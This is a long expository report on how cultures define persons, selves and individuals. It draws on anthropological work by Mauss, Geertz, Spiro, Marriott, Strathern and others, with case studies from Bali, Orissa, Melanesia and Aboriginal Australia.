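# Who and What Counts as a Person Across Cultures

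## What is being compared: human beings, selves and persons

A person is a being that a community treats as a participant in social life, with claims on others and duties towards them. Societies differ widely in what they treat as a person. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua, and human representatives now act on its behalf. In many societies, a baby a few days old has no name, and its kin do not yet count it as a full member of the group. Whether something is biologically human therefore does not determine whether a community treats it as a person.

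People differ on whether to count ancestors, slaves, animals, spirits and patients whose brains have stopped working as persons. It is not obvious whether they disagree about the same thing or have different things in mind. The question is hard even to state, because scholars have freely used "person", "self" and "individual" interchangeably.

### Three words that run together

The anthropologist Spiro (1993), in *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar" within the Context of the World Cultures?*, counted seven meanings of "self" in the scholarly literature. They include the whole individual, a society's idea of the individual, a soul or ego inside the individual, the personality, the awareness of being separate from other people, and someone's mental picture of themselves. Authors rarely said which they meant. Two studies of "the self" in two countries may therefore be about different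 things, and their findings may differ only because they define the word differently.

Grace Harris, another anthropologist, proposed a cleaner division in a 1989 article, which is condensed in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1989*, a collection of student summaries. Her "individual" is a single member of the human kind. A "self" is a locus of experience, including the experience of being someone in particular. A "person" is an agent in society, someone whose conduct others regard as action rather than mere behaviour.

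"Human being" is a safer term than "individual" for a member of the species, because "individual" can also mean an independent moral being. Tsékénis, in *Exploring the production of knowledge on African realities*, recalls that the French anthropologist Louis Dumont had to distinguish the two meanings. Every society contains individuals in the first sense, creatures that speak, think and will, but only some make the individual in the second sense the bearer of their highest value.

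A human being is a member of the biological species, whatever standing a society gives them. A self is the subject of a being's own experience. A person is a being that a community treats as a participant in social life. A being can fit one of these definitions without fitting all three. A corpse is human, but on Harris's account it is no longer a person, since it cannot act. Enslaved Africans in America were human beings with selves like anyone else's, but the people who held them as property refused to treat them as persons.

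Harris's scheme is too narrow for comparison in one respect. According to one of the summaries, she held that a person must be human, though not every human is a person. *The continuous and discontinuous person* (Lambek 2013) describes people on Mayotte, an island in the Indian Ocean, and in north-west Madagascar who regard spirits as persons. The spirits speak through mediums in trance. People there treat each spirit as a person in its own right, with the same identity from one appearance to the next, and hold it accountable for what it does. A definition that required persons to be human would exclude these spirits before anyone had looked at how people deal with them.

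According to *Circumcision and Psychogenesis*, a chapter on the initiation of adolescent boys, Harris held that people everywhere conceive of human beings in all three ways, but that the scope of each idea and the links between them differ widely. She argued that the idea of the self is universal because people could not hold one another to account unless they assumed that more or less the same selves persist from day to day. Without that assumption, for example, a lender could not expect a borrower to repay a debt. Marcel Mauss, whose 1938 essay began the anthropological study of the person, had already claimed that every human being has always been aware of his own body and individuality. He thought that the notion people form of this awareness changes over history. He asserted the universal part more than he showed it, and he left the study of it to linguists and psychologists.

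### Three ways of differing

Societies can differ over which beings are persons, what makes a being a person, and what follows from being one. Researchers can easily find a difference of one kind and report it as another.

Cultures disagree most visibly about which beings are persons. *People are STRANGE*, an essay on the archaeology of the self, draws on ethnographies from South India, Siberia and Amazonia in which being human does not define who is a person. Other communities exclude some humans. Personhood can also be a matter of degree. *Rituals of Infant Death*, a study of Islamic personhood, notes that some societies deny full personhood to women and children, and that in others people acquire it gradually through puberty, marriage and parenthood and complete it only at death.

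Societies can agree on who is a person but disagree on what makes them one. In some, birth alone may be enough. In others, a baby becomes a person through what adults do to it, such as washing it, examining its body, naming it, baptising it or granting it rights of inheritance. According to a saying in Kibushy, a language of Mayotte, what makes a person a person is other persons. Two villages might both regard every one-year-old as a person, one because the child was born to a human mother and the other because the elders have named it. The difference would show only if a baby died before its naming, when the first village would hold a funeral and the second would not.

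Lambek reports Paul Christopher Johnson's historical argument that John Locke and other early modern European philosophers defined the accountable person partly by contrast with people outside Europe who underwent what Europeans called spirit possession. The parties to a contract must speak their own will and still be the same parties next year. People whom a spirit could take over seemed to fail both conditions, which made it easy to see them as possible property rather than as owners of it. People on Mayotte see the same kind of trances but don't draw that conclusion. They carefully treat the medium and the spirit as two persons, each answerable for its own acts, so contracts still hold. Both groups roughly agree that a person must be answerable over time, but they disagree about whether possession destroys that, and the Europeans linked their answer to slavery and colonial rule.

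### Sharing a word, sharing an idea

The philosophical distinction between a concept and a conception helps clarify what kind of disagreement is at issue. A concept is a shared idea, and a conception is one of several rival accounts of what falls under it and why. When two sisters divide a cake, one may say that equal slices are fair and the other that whoever baked it should have more. They can argue about fairness because they share the concept, but they have different conceptions of it.

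The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. The extension of "national capital" includes Canberra but not Sydney, and someone can understand the concept perfectly well and still be mistaken about its extension by including Sydney. A referent is what a word or concept picks out in the world. A child who thinks of water as the stuff that comes out of the tap and a chemist who thinks of it as H₂O have very different ideas of it, but the word has the same referent for both, so the chemist can teach the child more about what the child was already talking about.

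These terms separate cases that look alike. Suppose an ethnographer writes that a certain people regard the bear as a person. They may share the reader's concept of a person but hold a different conception of it, on which bears qualify. Then they and the reader disagree, and one side might persuade the other. Or the local word may mean something like "being with a will of its own", and the ethnographer may have chosen "person" as the nearest English word. Then a reader who denies that bears are persons does not contradict them. Harris warned that writers slide between using "individual", "self" and "person" as names for local ideas and using them as their own analytical tools. After presenting the cases, this report considers whether one concept underlies all the local words.

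### What the evidence can bear

Ethnography, the record an observer makes by living among people for months or years, provides the broadest evidence. An ethnographer can see whom people greet, feed, blame and bury, and being treated in these ways makes somebody a person in the sense used here. But ethnographers also record much ritual and formal teaching, and ritual statements are not proof of how people reason in daily life.

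Among the Dinka, cattle herders of southern Sudan, a man who is late getting home might tie a tuft of grass to delay the meal at the end of his journey. Godfrey Lienhardt, who lived with the Dinka for about three years in the late 1940s, denied that any Dinka thinks the knot has secured the result, though an outsider could easily conclude that the man believes knots delay cooking. As retold in Luhrmann's *Mind* (2021), a survey of how societies imagine mental life, Lienhardt saw the knot as an outward model of the man's wish that prepares him to act but does not replace the walking.

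The general problem is that doctrine and unprompted judgement can differ. Doctrine is what people say is true when asked about official or religious belief. Unprompted judgements are those they make without an official answer in mind, such as when they blame someone, become frightened or guess how a story ends. Spiro found this difference in Burma, where he went to study how the Theravada Buddhist belief that there is no lasting self affected people's economy and politics. Within a few months he had to change his plans, because the villagers did believe in a lasting self. They believed in it partly because they felt they had one, and partly because they hoped for a happier rebirth and saw no point in it unless they themselves would be there to enjoy it.

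Spiro's evidence came largely from interviews, so his villagers were also answering questions, and they might have put things differently to a monk. Still, the interviews show that a people's sacred texts are a poor guide to what its members think about themselves. Spiro makes the same criticism of scholars who infer a people's idea of the self from its symbols. He asks how they chose those symbols out of the thousands in any culture, how they know the symbols carry the meanings they give them, and what could prove them wrong if they never ask people about their own experience.

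Doctrine is still connected to experience. Luhrmann's comparative project, with fieldwork in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, found that the more people endorsed the idea that thoughts and spirits can pass in and out of minds, the more often they reported hearing voices and sensing presences. This is a correlation, and vivid experiences may well produce the belief as much as the belief produces them. Lambek argues that a ritual not only depicts social relations but also creates commitments by which people later judge one another, much as a wedding makes two people married. If he is right, rituals are better evidence about persons than about selves. A naming ceremony, for example, is strong evidence of a baby's standing, because the ceremony confers it, but weak evidence of what the parents feel or infer when they look at the baby.

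Evidence from language is easier to check. Franz Boas and later A. Irving Hallowell pointed out that all languages can distinguish "I", "you" and "he" or "she", and Hallowell took this as a sign that people everywhere tell themselves apart from others. This is good support for a universal sense of self, but it has no bearing on who counts as a person, since one can say "you" to a river. Missing words are even weaker evidence. The Chewong of Malaysia have very few terms for inner states, yet Signe Howell, who studied them, found them much concerned with suppressing their emotions, for fear of the ghosts and spirits that prey on people who fail to.

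Common sayings also need careful interpretation. In a number of South Pacific societies, people insist that nobody can know what is in another's mind. They may mean that it is impossible, or only that it is rude to try. Anthropologists still argue over whether the saying makes people less able to work out what others are thinking.

Legal texts have the advantage of being exact and dated, and a statute shows what officials will enforce. A legal person is an entity that the law lets hold rights or duties, whether or not anyone thinks it has a mind. A company, for example, can own land and be sued, but its shareholders do not suppose that it feels anything. Legal personhood therefore cannot show by itself that people regard something as a fellow participant in their lives, though it may record a conviction they held long before the statute. Nor does a lack of legal standing show that people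 do not regard someone this way, since a court may deny standing to people whom their neighbours love and respect.

Experiments come closest to unprompted judgement, because an experimenter can ask a question that has no official answer. Rita Astuti worked with the Vezo of Madagascar, who say that the adults who care for a child make it what it is, including whom it resembles. She told Vezo adults a story about a baby left alone in the bush after bandits attacked its parents, then found and raised by another couple. They said that the child's body would take after its birth parents and its opinions after the couple who raised it. So they distinguished what a child inherits from what it learns, although their statements about kinship seem to deny this distinction. Her result does not make those statements false, because when the Vezo say that birth parents have no exclusive right to a child,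 they may be stating a rule about authority, which a story about resemblance does not test.

Experiments can also mislead, because an unfamiliar task can make competent adults look like children. In 1979 C. R. Hallpike reported that adult villagers in Melanesia said the amount of water changed when someone poured it from a tall thin glass into a short fat one. Western children give that answer until about age seven, and Hallpike concluded that the villagers reasoned like preschoolers. Other anthropologists rejected this, and Luhrmann takes the result as a sign that such tasks rest on assumptions, for instance about why anyone would ask such a question. Framing affects answers even when the task makes sense to everyone. In another study, the Vezo were more willing to attribute thoughts and feelings to a dead man than hunger, and the gap widened when the experimenters first led them to think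 about religion.

Each method has its own bias, so a comparison is reliable only when it uses the same kind of evidence for both groups. Spiro imagines one study that finds a strongly separate self in a group's symbols, and another that finds the opposite in a second group's behaviour. The difference might come entirely from the methods. The risk is greatest when one of the groups is the scholar's own, because a writer can compare Europe's official ideals with everyday conduct in an African village without noticing that the evidence differs in kind. In *On Personhood*, John and Jean Comaroff insist that the autonomous person of Western thought is itself an ideology, and that no such person exists in Europe or anywhere else.

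## The claim that the Western idea of the person is unusual

The Western ideal of the autonomous person may be one that few other societies share, even if, as the Comaroffs argue, no European lives up to it. Marcel Mauss traced how Europe developed its idea of the person over some two thousand years. Later anthropologists and psychologists instead compared living peoples, using fieldwork, word counts and questionnaires.

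### Mauss's history of a notion

Mauss (1938), in *Une catégorie de l'esprit humain* ("A category of the human mind"), began with societies in which, as he saw it, a person was a role. Among the Zuñi of New Mexico, each clan owned a fixed stock of names, and a man's name determined his part in clan life. Among the Kwakiutl of Canada's Pacific coast, nobles took new names as they rose in rank, and the names came with titles, masks and dances that had belonged to an ancestor. A man who killed the owner of a name, or seized his ritual emblems, could take over the name along with the owner's goods and obligations. Mauss called a person defined by such a role a *personnage*, a character as in a play.

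The Latin *persona* originally meant a mask. On Mauss's account, the Romans made it a legal status. A free citizen had a *persona*, and could therefore own property and go to court, while a slave had none. Stoic philosophers added the idea that a person has a conscience, and so answers to himself as well as to a magistrate. Christian theologians then had to explain how God could be three persons in one substance and how Christ could be one person with two natures. In doing so, they defined a person as a rational substance, single and indivisible, and extended the idea to every human soul, slave or free.

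The last stage came with German philosophers of the late eighteenth century. Kant made the sacredness of the individual consciousness a condition of morality. Fichte then held that every act of consciousness is an act of a self, which made the self a condition of knowledge too. Mauss dated a revolution in people's outlook from that point.

In Mauss's account, the notion of the person has a history but the sense of self does not. A Kwakiutl noble who takes his grandfather's name still knows that his hunger is his own. But if Mauss is right, he lacks the idea that he would keep a moral standing if he lost every name and office.

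The weak part of Mauss's account is the order of its stages. The Zuñi and Kwakiutl he described lived in the nineteenth century and were not ancestors of the Romans, so their customs cannot show what came before Roman law. *Comment Marcel Mauss croyait à l'origine romaine de la Civilisation* (2018), a French article on the lecture, presents him as using the idea of the person as evidence of how Western civilisation evolved. That use of the idea depends on other traditions not having developed it as far. Mauss credited ancient India with an early idea of a separate self, but he thought that Indian schools, including the Buddhists, had dissolved it again. The historian Mark Elvin, whom Spiro cites, found a Chinese poem from the first millennium BC whose speaker sees herself as a coherent and lasting being who makes decisions and is responsible for them. Mauss could still be right about Roman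 law, since the poem is not evidence about law, but it makes it harder to treat the individual self as a European discovery.

### Java, Bali and Morocco

The best-known comparison of living societies comes from the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz. In *From the Native's Point of View* (1974), he described the Western person as a bounded and unique whole, a centre of awareness, feeling, judgement and action that stands apart from other such wholes and from its surroundings. He called this "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures". He granted that every society, as far as he could see, has some idea of the human individual and tells it apart from animals, gods and lifeless things, so he was claiming only that the content of the Western idea is unusual.

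Geertz doubted that anthropologists could feel their way into other people's minds. Instead, he studied the words, titles and customs people use to identify one another. In the Javanese town where he worked in the 1950s, people divided human life into an inside, the flow of feeling, and an outside, made up of speech, posture and movement. They thought both were fundamentally the same in everyone. A civilised person smoothed the inside through meditation and the outside through etiquette. Geertz knew a young man who, after his wife died suddenly, greeted everyone with a set smile, apologised formally for her absence, and tried through mystical techniques to flatten what he called the hills and valleys of his feeling.

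In Geertz's account, the Balinese see a person as a role, like a part in a play that never ends. Balinese children receive birth-order names from "first-born" to "fourth-born", and a fifth child is "first-born" again. Stillborn children are counted too, so the name is a poor guide to a person's place among their living siblings. Geertz thought this was the point, because the names present births as an endless repetition of four positions. He argued that titles for caste, kinship and sex work the same way. The Balinese also feel *lek*, which he translated as stage fright, the fear that the individual will show through the role.

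Moroccans identify one another by a *nisba*, an adjective formed from a place, tribe, trade or sect, and which one they use depends on who is talking. One man Geertz knew was a Sefroui, after the town of Sefrou, to his workmates in Fez. In Sefrou, people outside his tribe called him a Yazghi, after the tribe, and his fellow tribesmen used the name of one of its subdivisions. In Egypt he would have been a Maghrebi, a North African. Yet Geertz also found Moroccans highly individualistic. Because a *nisba* gives only a person's social position, people are free to bargain with, befriend and outwit one another.

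These cases support a claim about how people identify each other in public, but they are weaker evidence of what it is like to be Javanese or Balinese. The widower had to work at being smooth because he was grieving for one particular woman. The cases are also few, and less independent than they look, since Java and Bali shared a culture until the fifteenth century.

### Describing an acquaintance in Orissa and Chicago

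In the early 1980s Richard Shweder and Edmund Bourne tried to measure such a contrast. They asked 70 people in Orissa, a state in eastern India, and 17 people in Chicago to describe people they knew well. They classified each description as abstract or concrete, and as context-free or context-dependent. "She is friendly" is abstract and context-free, because it names a trait without limiting it to a situation. "She brings cakes to my family on festival days" is concrete and context-dependent, because it names an act, its beneficiaries and an occasion.

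The Americans gave far more descriptions of the first kind. Shweder and Bourne concluded that Americans have an egocentric conception of the person as an autonomous individual who exists prior to society. They argued that Indians have a sociocentric conception, which does not separate the person from the role and puts the good of the group above the individual's interests.

Spiro objected that the two groups differed in many ways besides culture. The Americans were five counselling psychologists, six nursery teachers and six members of a college fraternity, and they described colleagues or fraternity brothers, whom they mostly met in one setting. The Oriyas, from Orissa, came from every local caste, and half were illiterate or had no schooling. They described friends, neighbours or workmates, whom they would see in many settings. The researchers also asked the Oriyas about personality, character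 and behaviour, but asked the Americans only about personality, which naturally leads people to name traits.

A 1987 replication with a random sample of 83 people in Chico, California, partly supports him. Its questions covered behaviour as well as personality. The Chico answers fell between those of the other two groups, and the answers of people over 50 were close to those of the Oriyas.

| Sample | Abstract descriptions | Context-free descriptions |
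|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Chico, over 50 | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Orissa | 35.2% | 50.4% |

Half of the Oriya descriptions were context-free, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Oriya cannot separate a person from a role. Spiro relies on that figure, but beyond the flaws in the design, he says less about the much wider gap between Chicago and Orissa in abstract descriptions. That gap is much smaller for the older Californians, so whatever produces it also varies within America.

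Another explanation is that the difference lies in habits of speech. Kashima, Kashima and colleagues (2006), in *Describing the social world*, asked 60 Korean and 60 Australian students to describe either individuals, families or relationships. If Westerners use trait words because they prize the individual, the difference should appear for individuals and shrink or reverse for families. Each description's score was its share of nouns and adjectives minus its share of verbs, so scores could range from −1 (only verbs) to 1 (only nouns and adjectives). Australians averaged 0.54 and Koreans −0.51, and the gap held for individuals, families and relationships. The Australians' general preference for nouns and adjectives over verbs could account statistically for their greater use of personality traits.

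The result undercuts the inference from trait words to individualism. The words still matter, because a listener takes "dishonest" to describe something more lasting than "told a lie". The result also concerns only Korean and English, so the same explanation may not apply to Oriya.

### Spiro's case against a peculiar West

More broadly, Spiro objected to the word "peculiar" because anthropologists had studied ideas of the self or person in only a small fraction of societies, so nobody could say what was normal. He also thought the word implied just two types of self, one Western and one found everywhere else, when non-Western selves must differ from each other as much as from any Western one.

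Spiro asked what it could mean to say that non-Western people include others within the boundaries of the self. If "self" means the body, then anyone who believes in germs, Westerners included, believes that foreign beings can enter it. If it means a person's mental picture of himself, psychiatrists regard mixing other people into that picture as a sign of serious illness. If it means an inner ego or soul, the claim is that most people barely distinguish themselves from others, which Spiro found very hard to comprehend.

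His Burmese evidence bears on this point as well as on the doctrine of no lasting self. The villagers held that a person's present and future lives result only from that person's own good and bad acts. People who counted others as part of the self would have no reason to make that distinction. The villagers reasoned about hell as they did about a happier rebirth, and asked why anyone should give up forbidden pleasures now if someone else would suffer for it in hell.

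Spiro mainly argues that scholars mistake a cultural ideal for the self that people experience. An American may introduce someone as a Park Avenue doctor who specialises in gastroenterology, and nobody concludes that the doctor has no sense of a private fate. Balinese titles don't show that Balinese people lack one either. Geertz's own account of *lek* seems to presuppose a private individual who might show through the role. Unni Wikan, who interviewed and observed people in northern Bali, explained their composure differently. Those she studied blamed half of all deaths on sorcery or poison by people close to the victim, so an angry face could be dangerous. After a guest left, one teacher told Wikan that she had been furious but had made her face look bright because she feared what the guest might do to her.

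Other fieldworkers reported something similar. Ernestine McHugh found that the Gurung of Nepal value relationships highly and disapprove of people who assert their own wishes. She also found that they see the skin as the boundary of the person, and she remarked that Geertz's description of the Western person would fit their idea of the soul well.

Thomas Hay compared how the Ojibwa of North America described themselves with how they behaved. Ojibwa adults said that they had no magical power and no capacity for anger, and they rarely showed anger. If they held back only because they feared magical revenge, they should have shown more anger towards children, who were thought to gain magical power only at puberty. In 600 cases where an adult might have been expected to get angry with a child, Hay found the same restraint. He concluded that adults unconsciously believed their own anger could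 make a child ill. Ordinary tenderness towards children might also explain the restraint, so the study is stronger evidence against accepting the Ojibwa's account of themselves than for Hay's explanation.

Spiro also thought that the Western side of the contrast was a caricature. William James, G. H. Mead and Isaiah Berlin all described a self that is thoroughly dependent on other people. Bereaved students in San Diego told interviewers that people should be strong and independent, and that they had tried to be, but also that they felt part of themselves had died. The students are better evidence than the theorists, who may have insisted on the social self because the people around them believed in an independent one.

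Geertz wrote that the Javanese, Balinese and Moroccan ideas of the person differ from one another as dramatically as they differ from the Western one, which answers the objection that he sorted the world into two types. An idea can be unusual without the others being alike, just as Basque is unusual among European languages although Greek and Finnish have little in common. A public idea of the person can also matter regardless of what people feel in private, because it determines what they must do to avoid disgrace.

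Spiro's methods have a bias of their own. He wrote that, from his theoretical perspective, a self without inner conflict is not credible. An observer who starts from that assumption and reads hidden motives into polite behaviour will find inner conflict in Bali and everywhere else. Geertz warned against this when he asked anthropologists to set the Western conception aside. But he also claimed to show how people "represent themselves to themselves", and for that he needed evidence of what they thought in private, which a list of titles cannot supply. Geertz's claim holds up better for persons, in the sense of public standing, than for selves.

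### Independent and interdependent selves

Spiro was responding to two social psychologists, Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama, who had turned the contrast into a theory of how minds work. In 1991 they proposed that Westerners mostly see the self as independent, a bundle of inner traits detached from its setting. They argued that people elsewhere tend to see it as interdependent, existing in relation to others and guided by what those others think and feel. They expected this difference to affect thinking, emotion and motivation. For example, they predicted that people with interdependent selves would feel anger less often and care more about helping others reach their goals.

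Japan was a central case for Markus and Kitayama, and Spiro answered with Eiko Tada's study of a Japanese farming village. Villagers told her that they worked hard for the sake of the household. Tada concluded that pride, self-esteem and a wish for power drove them at least as much, and the villagers described people as self-centred and envious at heart. They valued the appearance of harmony because they did not expect real harmony. Markus and Kitayama conceded that most people in the West are much less self-reliant than their ideology suggests they should be. They could still say that the ideals differ and that ideals affect conduct. A survey can test whether the ideals differ along a single line from independent to interdependent.

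For years researchers tested this claim mainly by comparing North Americans with East Asians, and they often failed to find the predicted difference with the standard questionnaires. In 2016 the psychologist Vivian Vignoles and a large international team published a much broader test. They developed a new questionnaire with 2,924 students in 16 countries, then gave it to 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. The answers varied along seven dimensions rather than one. These included whether people see themselves as different from others or similar to them, whether they make their own decisions or accept influence, whether they rely on themselves or on others, and whether they say what they think or try to preserve harmony.

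A group could be independent in one way and interdependent in another. Some of the predictions about the West held, but no region was simply its opposite. The mixture of independence and interdependence varied with a society's wealth, its religious heritage and how far it put the group before the individual.

Latin America is the hardest region to place on a single line between individualism and collectivism. In a 2022 review of the multinational data, Kuba Krys and colleagues found that Latin Americans endorse collectivist values at least as strongly as East Asians do, yet describe themselves as independent in most respects at least as strongly as Westerners do. Loyalty to a group and a strong sense of being one's own person evidently go together easily, as Geertz had seen in the Moroccan market.

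Questionnaires record how people describe themselves, so Spiro's worry about ideals applies to these surveys too. People may also rate themselves against their neighbours, and a Japanese student who calls herself outspoken may mean that she is outspoken for Japan. The surveys asked how people act and feel among others. They did not cover a stranger possibility that anthropologists have reported from South Asia and Melanesia, that a person is physically made of what other people have given.

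## Persons made of parts and relations in South Asia and Melanesia

Anthropologists use the word dividual for a divisible person, one who consists of substances and relations that come from others. The American anthropologist McKim Marriott used the term for Hindu India in 1976. In 1988 the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern applied it to Melanesia, the islands from New Guinea to Fiji. They meant rather different things by it, but later writers have often merged the two meanings and contrasted both with a Western individual.

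### Coded substance in India

Marriott started from David Schneider's argument that Americans think of relatives as sharing two separate things, a substance such as blood and a code for how relatives should behave. *The Lateral Development of the “Dividual” in Anthropology* (Nakazora, 2016) describes how Marriott combined the two in his account of India. In his view, Hindus treat what a person's body consists of and how that person ought to act as a single coded substance, which passes between people through food, sexual fluids and everyday conversation.

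On Marriott's account, a man who eats rice cooked by a neighbour absorbs a little of the neighbour's nature, including moral qualities, and his own character changes slightly. He also gives off particles of himself, which can reproduce something of his nature in the people he deals with. Over a lifetime he becomes a composite of everything he has taken in. This would explain why caste rules have controlled so closely who may cook for whom and who may marry whom.

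Marriott drew mostly on ritual and on Ayurveda, the classical Indian system of medicine, so his evidence is closer to doctrine than to people's unprompted judgements. *Gender, Exchange and Person in a Fishing Community in Kerala, South India* (Busby, 1995) cites the anthropologist Jonathan Parry, who found the idea of fluid persons hard to reconcile with the robust and stable sense of self that many of his Indian friends projected. Parry took such talk as a warning that people who stray from established dealings between castes risk falling apart.

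Valentine Daniel made a strong case from his work among Tamils that persons are fluid, but he also recorded a limit to this fluidity. His informants distinguished *kunam*, a deep, inborn and mostly unchanging quality, from *putti*, a surface trait that food, company and place can alter. One explained that a calf living with a pig will eat faeces, but will go back to grass when it returns to pasture. The calf eats faeces because of a *putti* it has picked up, while the pig does so because of its *kunam*. Caroline Osella found a very similar distinction in Kerala. People there readily told her that others could influence them, but they talked about the fixed core only when she probed.

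Halliburton, in *Rethinking Anthropological Studies of the Body*, questions Marriott's account on different grounds. He worked in Kerala with people suffering from mental illness or possession, and rejects the common contrast between Westerners who divide mind from body and everyone else, who supposedly lives only in the body.

Indians also disagree about how fluid a person is. In Garhwal, in the Himalaya of north India, husbands and fathers-in-law told William Sax that marriage transforms a bride because moving to a new village changes her nature. The women said that her native village affects her too strongly for the change to be complete. They went back for the annual festival of the goddess Nandadevi, and people expected misfortune if any daughter of the village stayed away. Sax pointed out that the men's view justified their privileged position. In Osella's village, low-caste people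 said that a person's surroundings could override the qualities of birth, while high-caste people said that surroundings could not change caste status. Marriott's dividual therefore partly represents one side of this disagreement.

Some people also count as more divisible than others. By the traditional rules, the death of a close relative pollutes a Brahman for ten days and a Shudra, a member of the lowest of the four classes, for thirty. Parry took this to mean that people of lesser purity are more closely bound to one another. He argued that high-caste men try to deny that they depend on anyone.

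### Detachable parts in Melanesia

In *The Gender of the Gift*, Strathern took the word "dividual" from Marriott but built her account around gifts. Bialecki and Daswani (2015), in *What is an individual?*, quote her description of Melanesian persons as "the plural and composite site of the relationships that produce them". A partible person is a dividual who can detach a part and give it to someone else. A pig or a shell can count as such a part if it carries a relationship that helped make the giver who he is.

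In *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value*, Graeber (2002) contrasts this idea with the Western assumption that everyone has a unique inner core that most people never see. The Melanesians Strathern describes either do not recognise such a core or attach little importance to it. A person has many potential identities, most of them hidden, and in each situation other people bring one of them into view. For example, a man might be a brother when he argues with his sister and a debtor when a visitor brings him a pig.

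Busby's *Permeable and Partible Persons* (1997) compared South Asia and Melanesia with each other, whereas most writers had compared each with the West. She did her fieldwork in Marianad, a Catholic fishing village in Kerala whose people share many ideas about bodies and substance with their Hindu neighbours. They hold that a father's and a mother's substances merge in the child and can't afterwards be told apart. In much of Melanesia, people say that the two stay separate. In one New Guinea society Busby describes, people believe that semen forms a child's lymphatic system and that children receive their life force from the parent of their own sex. The Indian body is permeable, in that it takes in substances that can't be separated out again, while the Melanesian body is partible, in that it is made of parts from several people, which can be detached and passed on.

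This difference affects what it means to be a man or a woman. In Marianad the merged body is wholly male or wholly female, and husband and wife are opposites who together make "one body". In Melanesia each body is a mosaic of male and female parts, so people have to show their gender by what they do. Foi men in Papua New Guinea believe that eating too much sago, which they regard as a female food, makes them ill, and they eat meat to restore their maleness.

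### One mortuary gift, step by step

When someone dies on Normanby Island, off the eastern end of New Guinea, a gift can both divide people and join them. Schram's *A society divided* describes mourning among the Auhelawa, who live on the island's south coast in about thirty lineages. Each lineage traces descent through women, so children belong to their mother's lineage and their father belongs to another.

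When an Auhelawa man dies, his own lineage hosts the feast. His children come as visitors, with other people whose fathers belonged to the host lineage. They bring pigs and yams, and they may not eat any of what they give. The word *bwabwale* means both the gift and the prohibition. The ban extends to cooking pots. When Schram's adoptive mother helped to cook part of such a gift in the village of her own father's lineage, she used only the hosts' pans, and the hosts borrowed hers to cook for her family. Without this exchange, her pans would have become forbidden to her.

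The gift creates a debt, which the hosts must repay in the same kind and amount when someone in the visitors' lineage dies. The exchange between the two sides therefore outlasts any one member. In Strathern's terms, the children owe their existence partly to their father's lineage, and with the pork and yams they hand back the part of themselves that came from him. Schram says more cautiously that by abstaining, the givers mark a division between themselves and the receivers, and so appear as one half of a whole. People at the feast can see who is related to the dead man through his mother and who through him, whereas in everyday life someone may be kin to the same neighbour in several ways.

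Not every Melanesian gift is a piece of a person. In *The Father's Tears*, Strathern (1997) discusses Raymond Kelly's account of marriage among the Etoro of Papua New Guinea. After a father has shared out the pig and shells he received for his daughter, he weeps for hours and wishes he could have her back. Kelly argues that the shells are meant to soothe his grief. Elsewhere in Papua New Guinea, people may treat such valuables as substitutes for a person or as rights in one, but the Etoro do not.

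### Hunger, theft and blame

Some anthropologists go too far in concluding from exchanges like these that Melanesians are not individuals at all. They reason that a person is made of what others have contributed and gives parts of that away in turn, so what someone is depends on the relationship involved, and no complete person exists before those relationships. But a person made of other people's contributions can still be one person, just as a necklace of other people's beads is one necklace. According to Schram, Strathern herself wrote that the Melanesian person is as much a dividual as an individual.

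The ban on eating the gift applies to everyone on the visitors' side, but each visitor goes without the pork individually, and the hosts watch how each one behaves. If a man went to his father's village and helped the father's lineage work in its cemetery, people would ask, "What is his dividing?" They would blame him individually for being on the wrong side, so both the sides and the individual matter.

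Several anthropologists have also described Aboriginal Australians as dividuals. *Anatomies of Relatedness* (Glaskin 2012) draws on fieldwork with the Bardi and Jawi, who live on the coast and islands of the north-west Kimberley. They treat a person's hair, name, shadow and home country as equivalent to the person. A relative may keep a dead person's hair, and people guard stray hairs for fear of sorcery. They also take a muscle twitch as news about kin. A twitch in the biceps concerns a brother-in-law or sister-in-law, one in the stomach a mother, and one below the knee a brother or cousin.

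Even so, some things belong to one body. When one of Glaskin's friends tried to stop two of his brothers from fighting a third, one of them fractured his arm with a stick. He told Glaskin that he felt like drinking because his brother had hurt him. Kinship made the injury worse, but the fractured arm was his alone. An elderly man felt damage to his land as pain in his own body. After a grader flattened his coastal sand dunes, he said, "it hurts my body", and wrapped his arms around himself.

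Possessions are less clearly one person's own. On a trip to Perth with a group of dancers, an elder won a fair sum at the casino. He moved from the group's hostel to Glaskin's house so that his relatives would not find out and demand a share, but he was restless there and kept telephoning them. He evidently thought he could keep the money, though only by hiding it. Responsibility for theft falls more clearly on one person. When someone falls ill, people may ask whether that person took resources from somebody else's country, tracing the illness to the sufferer's own act.

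A quarrel between two people from different families immediately involves everyone in both, and blame spreads to relatives whatever part they had in it. In 1998 relatives flew about a thousand kilometres to the community of One Arm Point to join a fight. The Bardi word *ruban* means both giving something in return and a revenge expedition. If a man can answer a blow by hitting the attacker's brother, the two brothers are interchangeable for that purpose, even though each feels only his own pain.

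Marshall Sahlins objected that the word "dividual" turns relations between people into attributes of a single person. Being a nephew, for example, is a relation between a boy and his uncle, not a part of the boy. The objection is reasonable for some uses of the term, but the Bardi do locate their relatives in their own muscles. Glaskin prefers the term "embodied relatedness", which keeps the bodily tie without implying that a person is made up of parts.

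Edward LiPuma, who worked among the Maring of the New Guinea Highlands, replied to the stronger claims in a 1998 essay. He argued that people in every society have both individual and dividual aspects, and that societies differ in which they emphasize. He thought the contrast had seemed so stark partly because scholars compared Melanesian life with Western ideology about the individual. Busby had similarly seen a difference of emphasis in India. LiPuma's claim would explain little if nobody could predict when each aspect becomes prominent. The Bardi cases suggest at least a rough pattern, in which the individual aspect is prominent in pain and hunger and the dividual aspect in debts and feuds.

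### Whether Christians are partible too

Christian conversion should show whether the emphasis on relations can change, because missionaries preached that each soul stands alone before God. Joel Robbins studied the Urapmin, charismatic Christians in Papua New Guinea who believe that each person is saved individually. In his account, they worry that they are not individual enough. Bialecki and Daswani describe how this new ideal troubles them, since it leaves out the sharing and mutual care that they also value.

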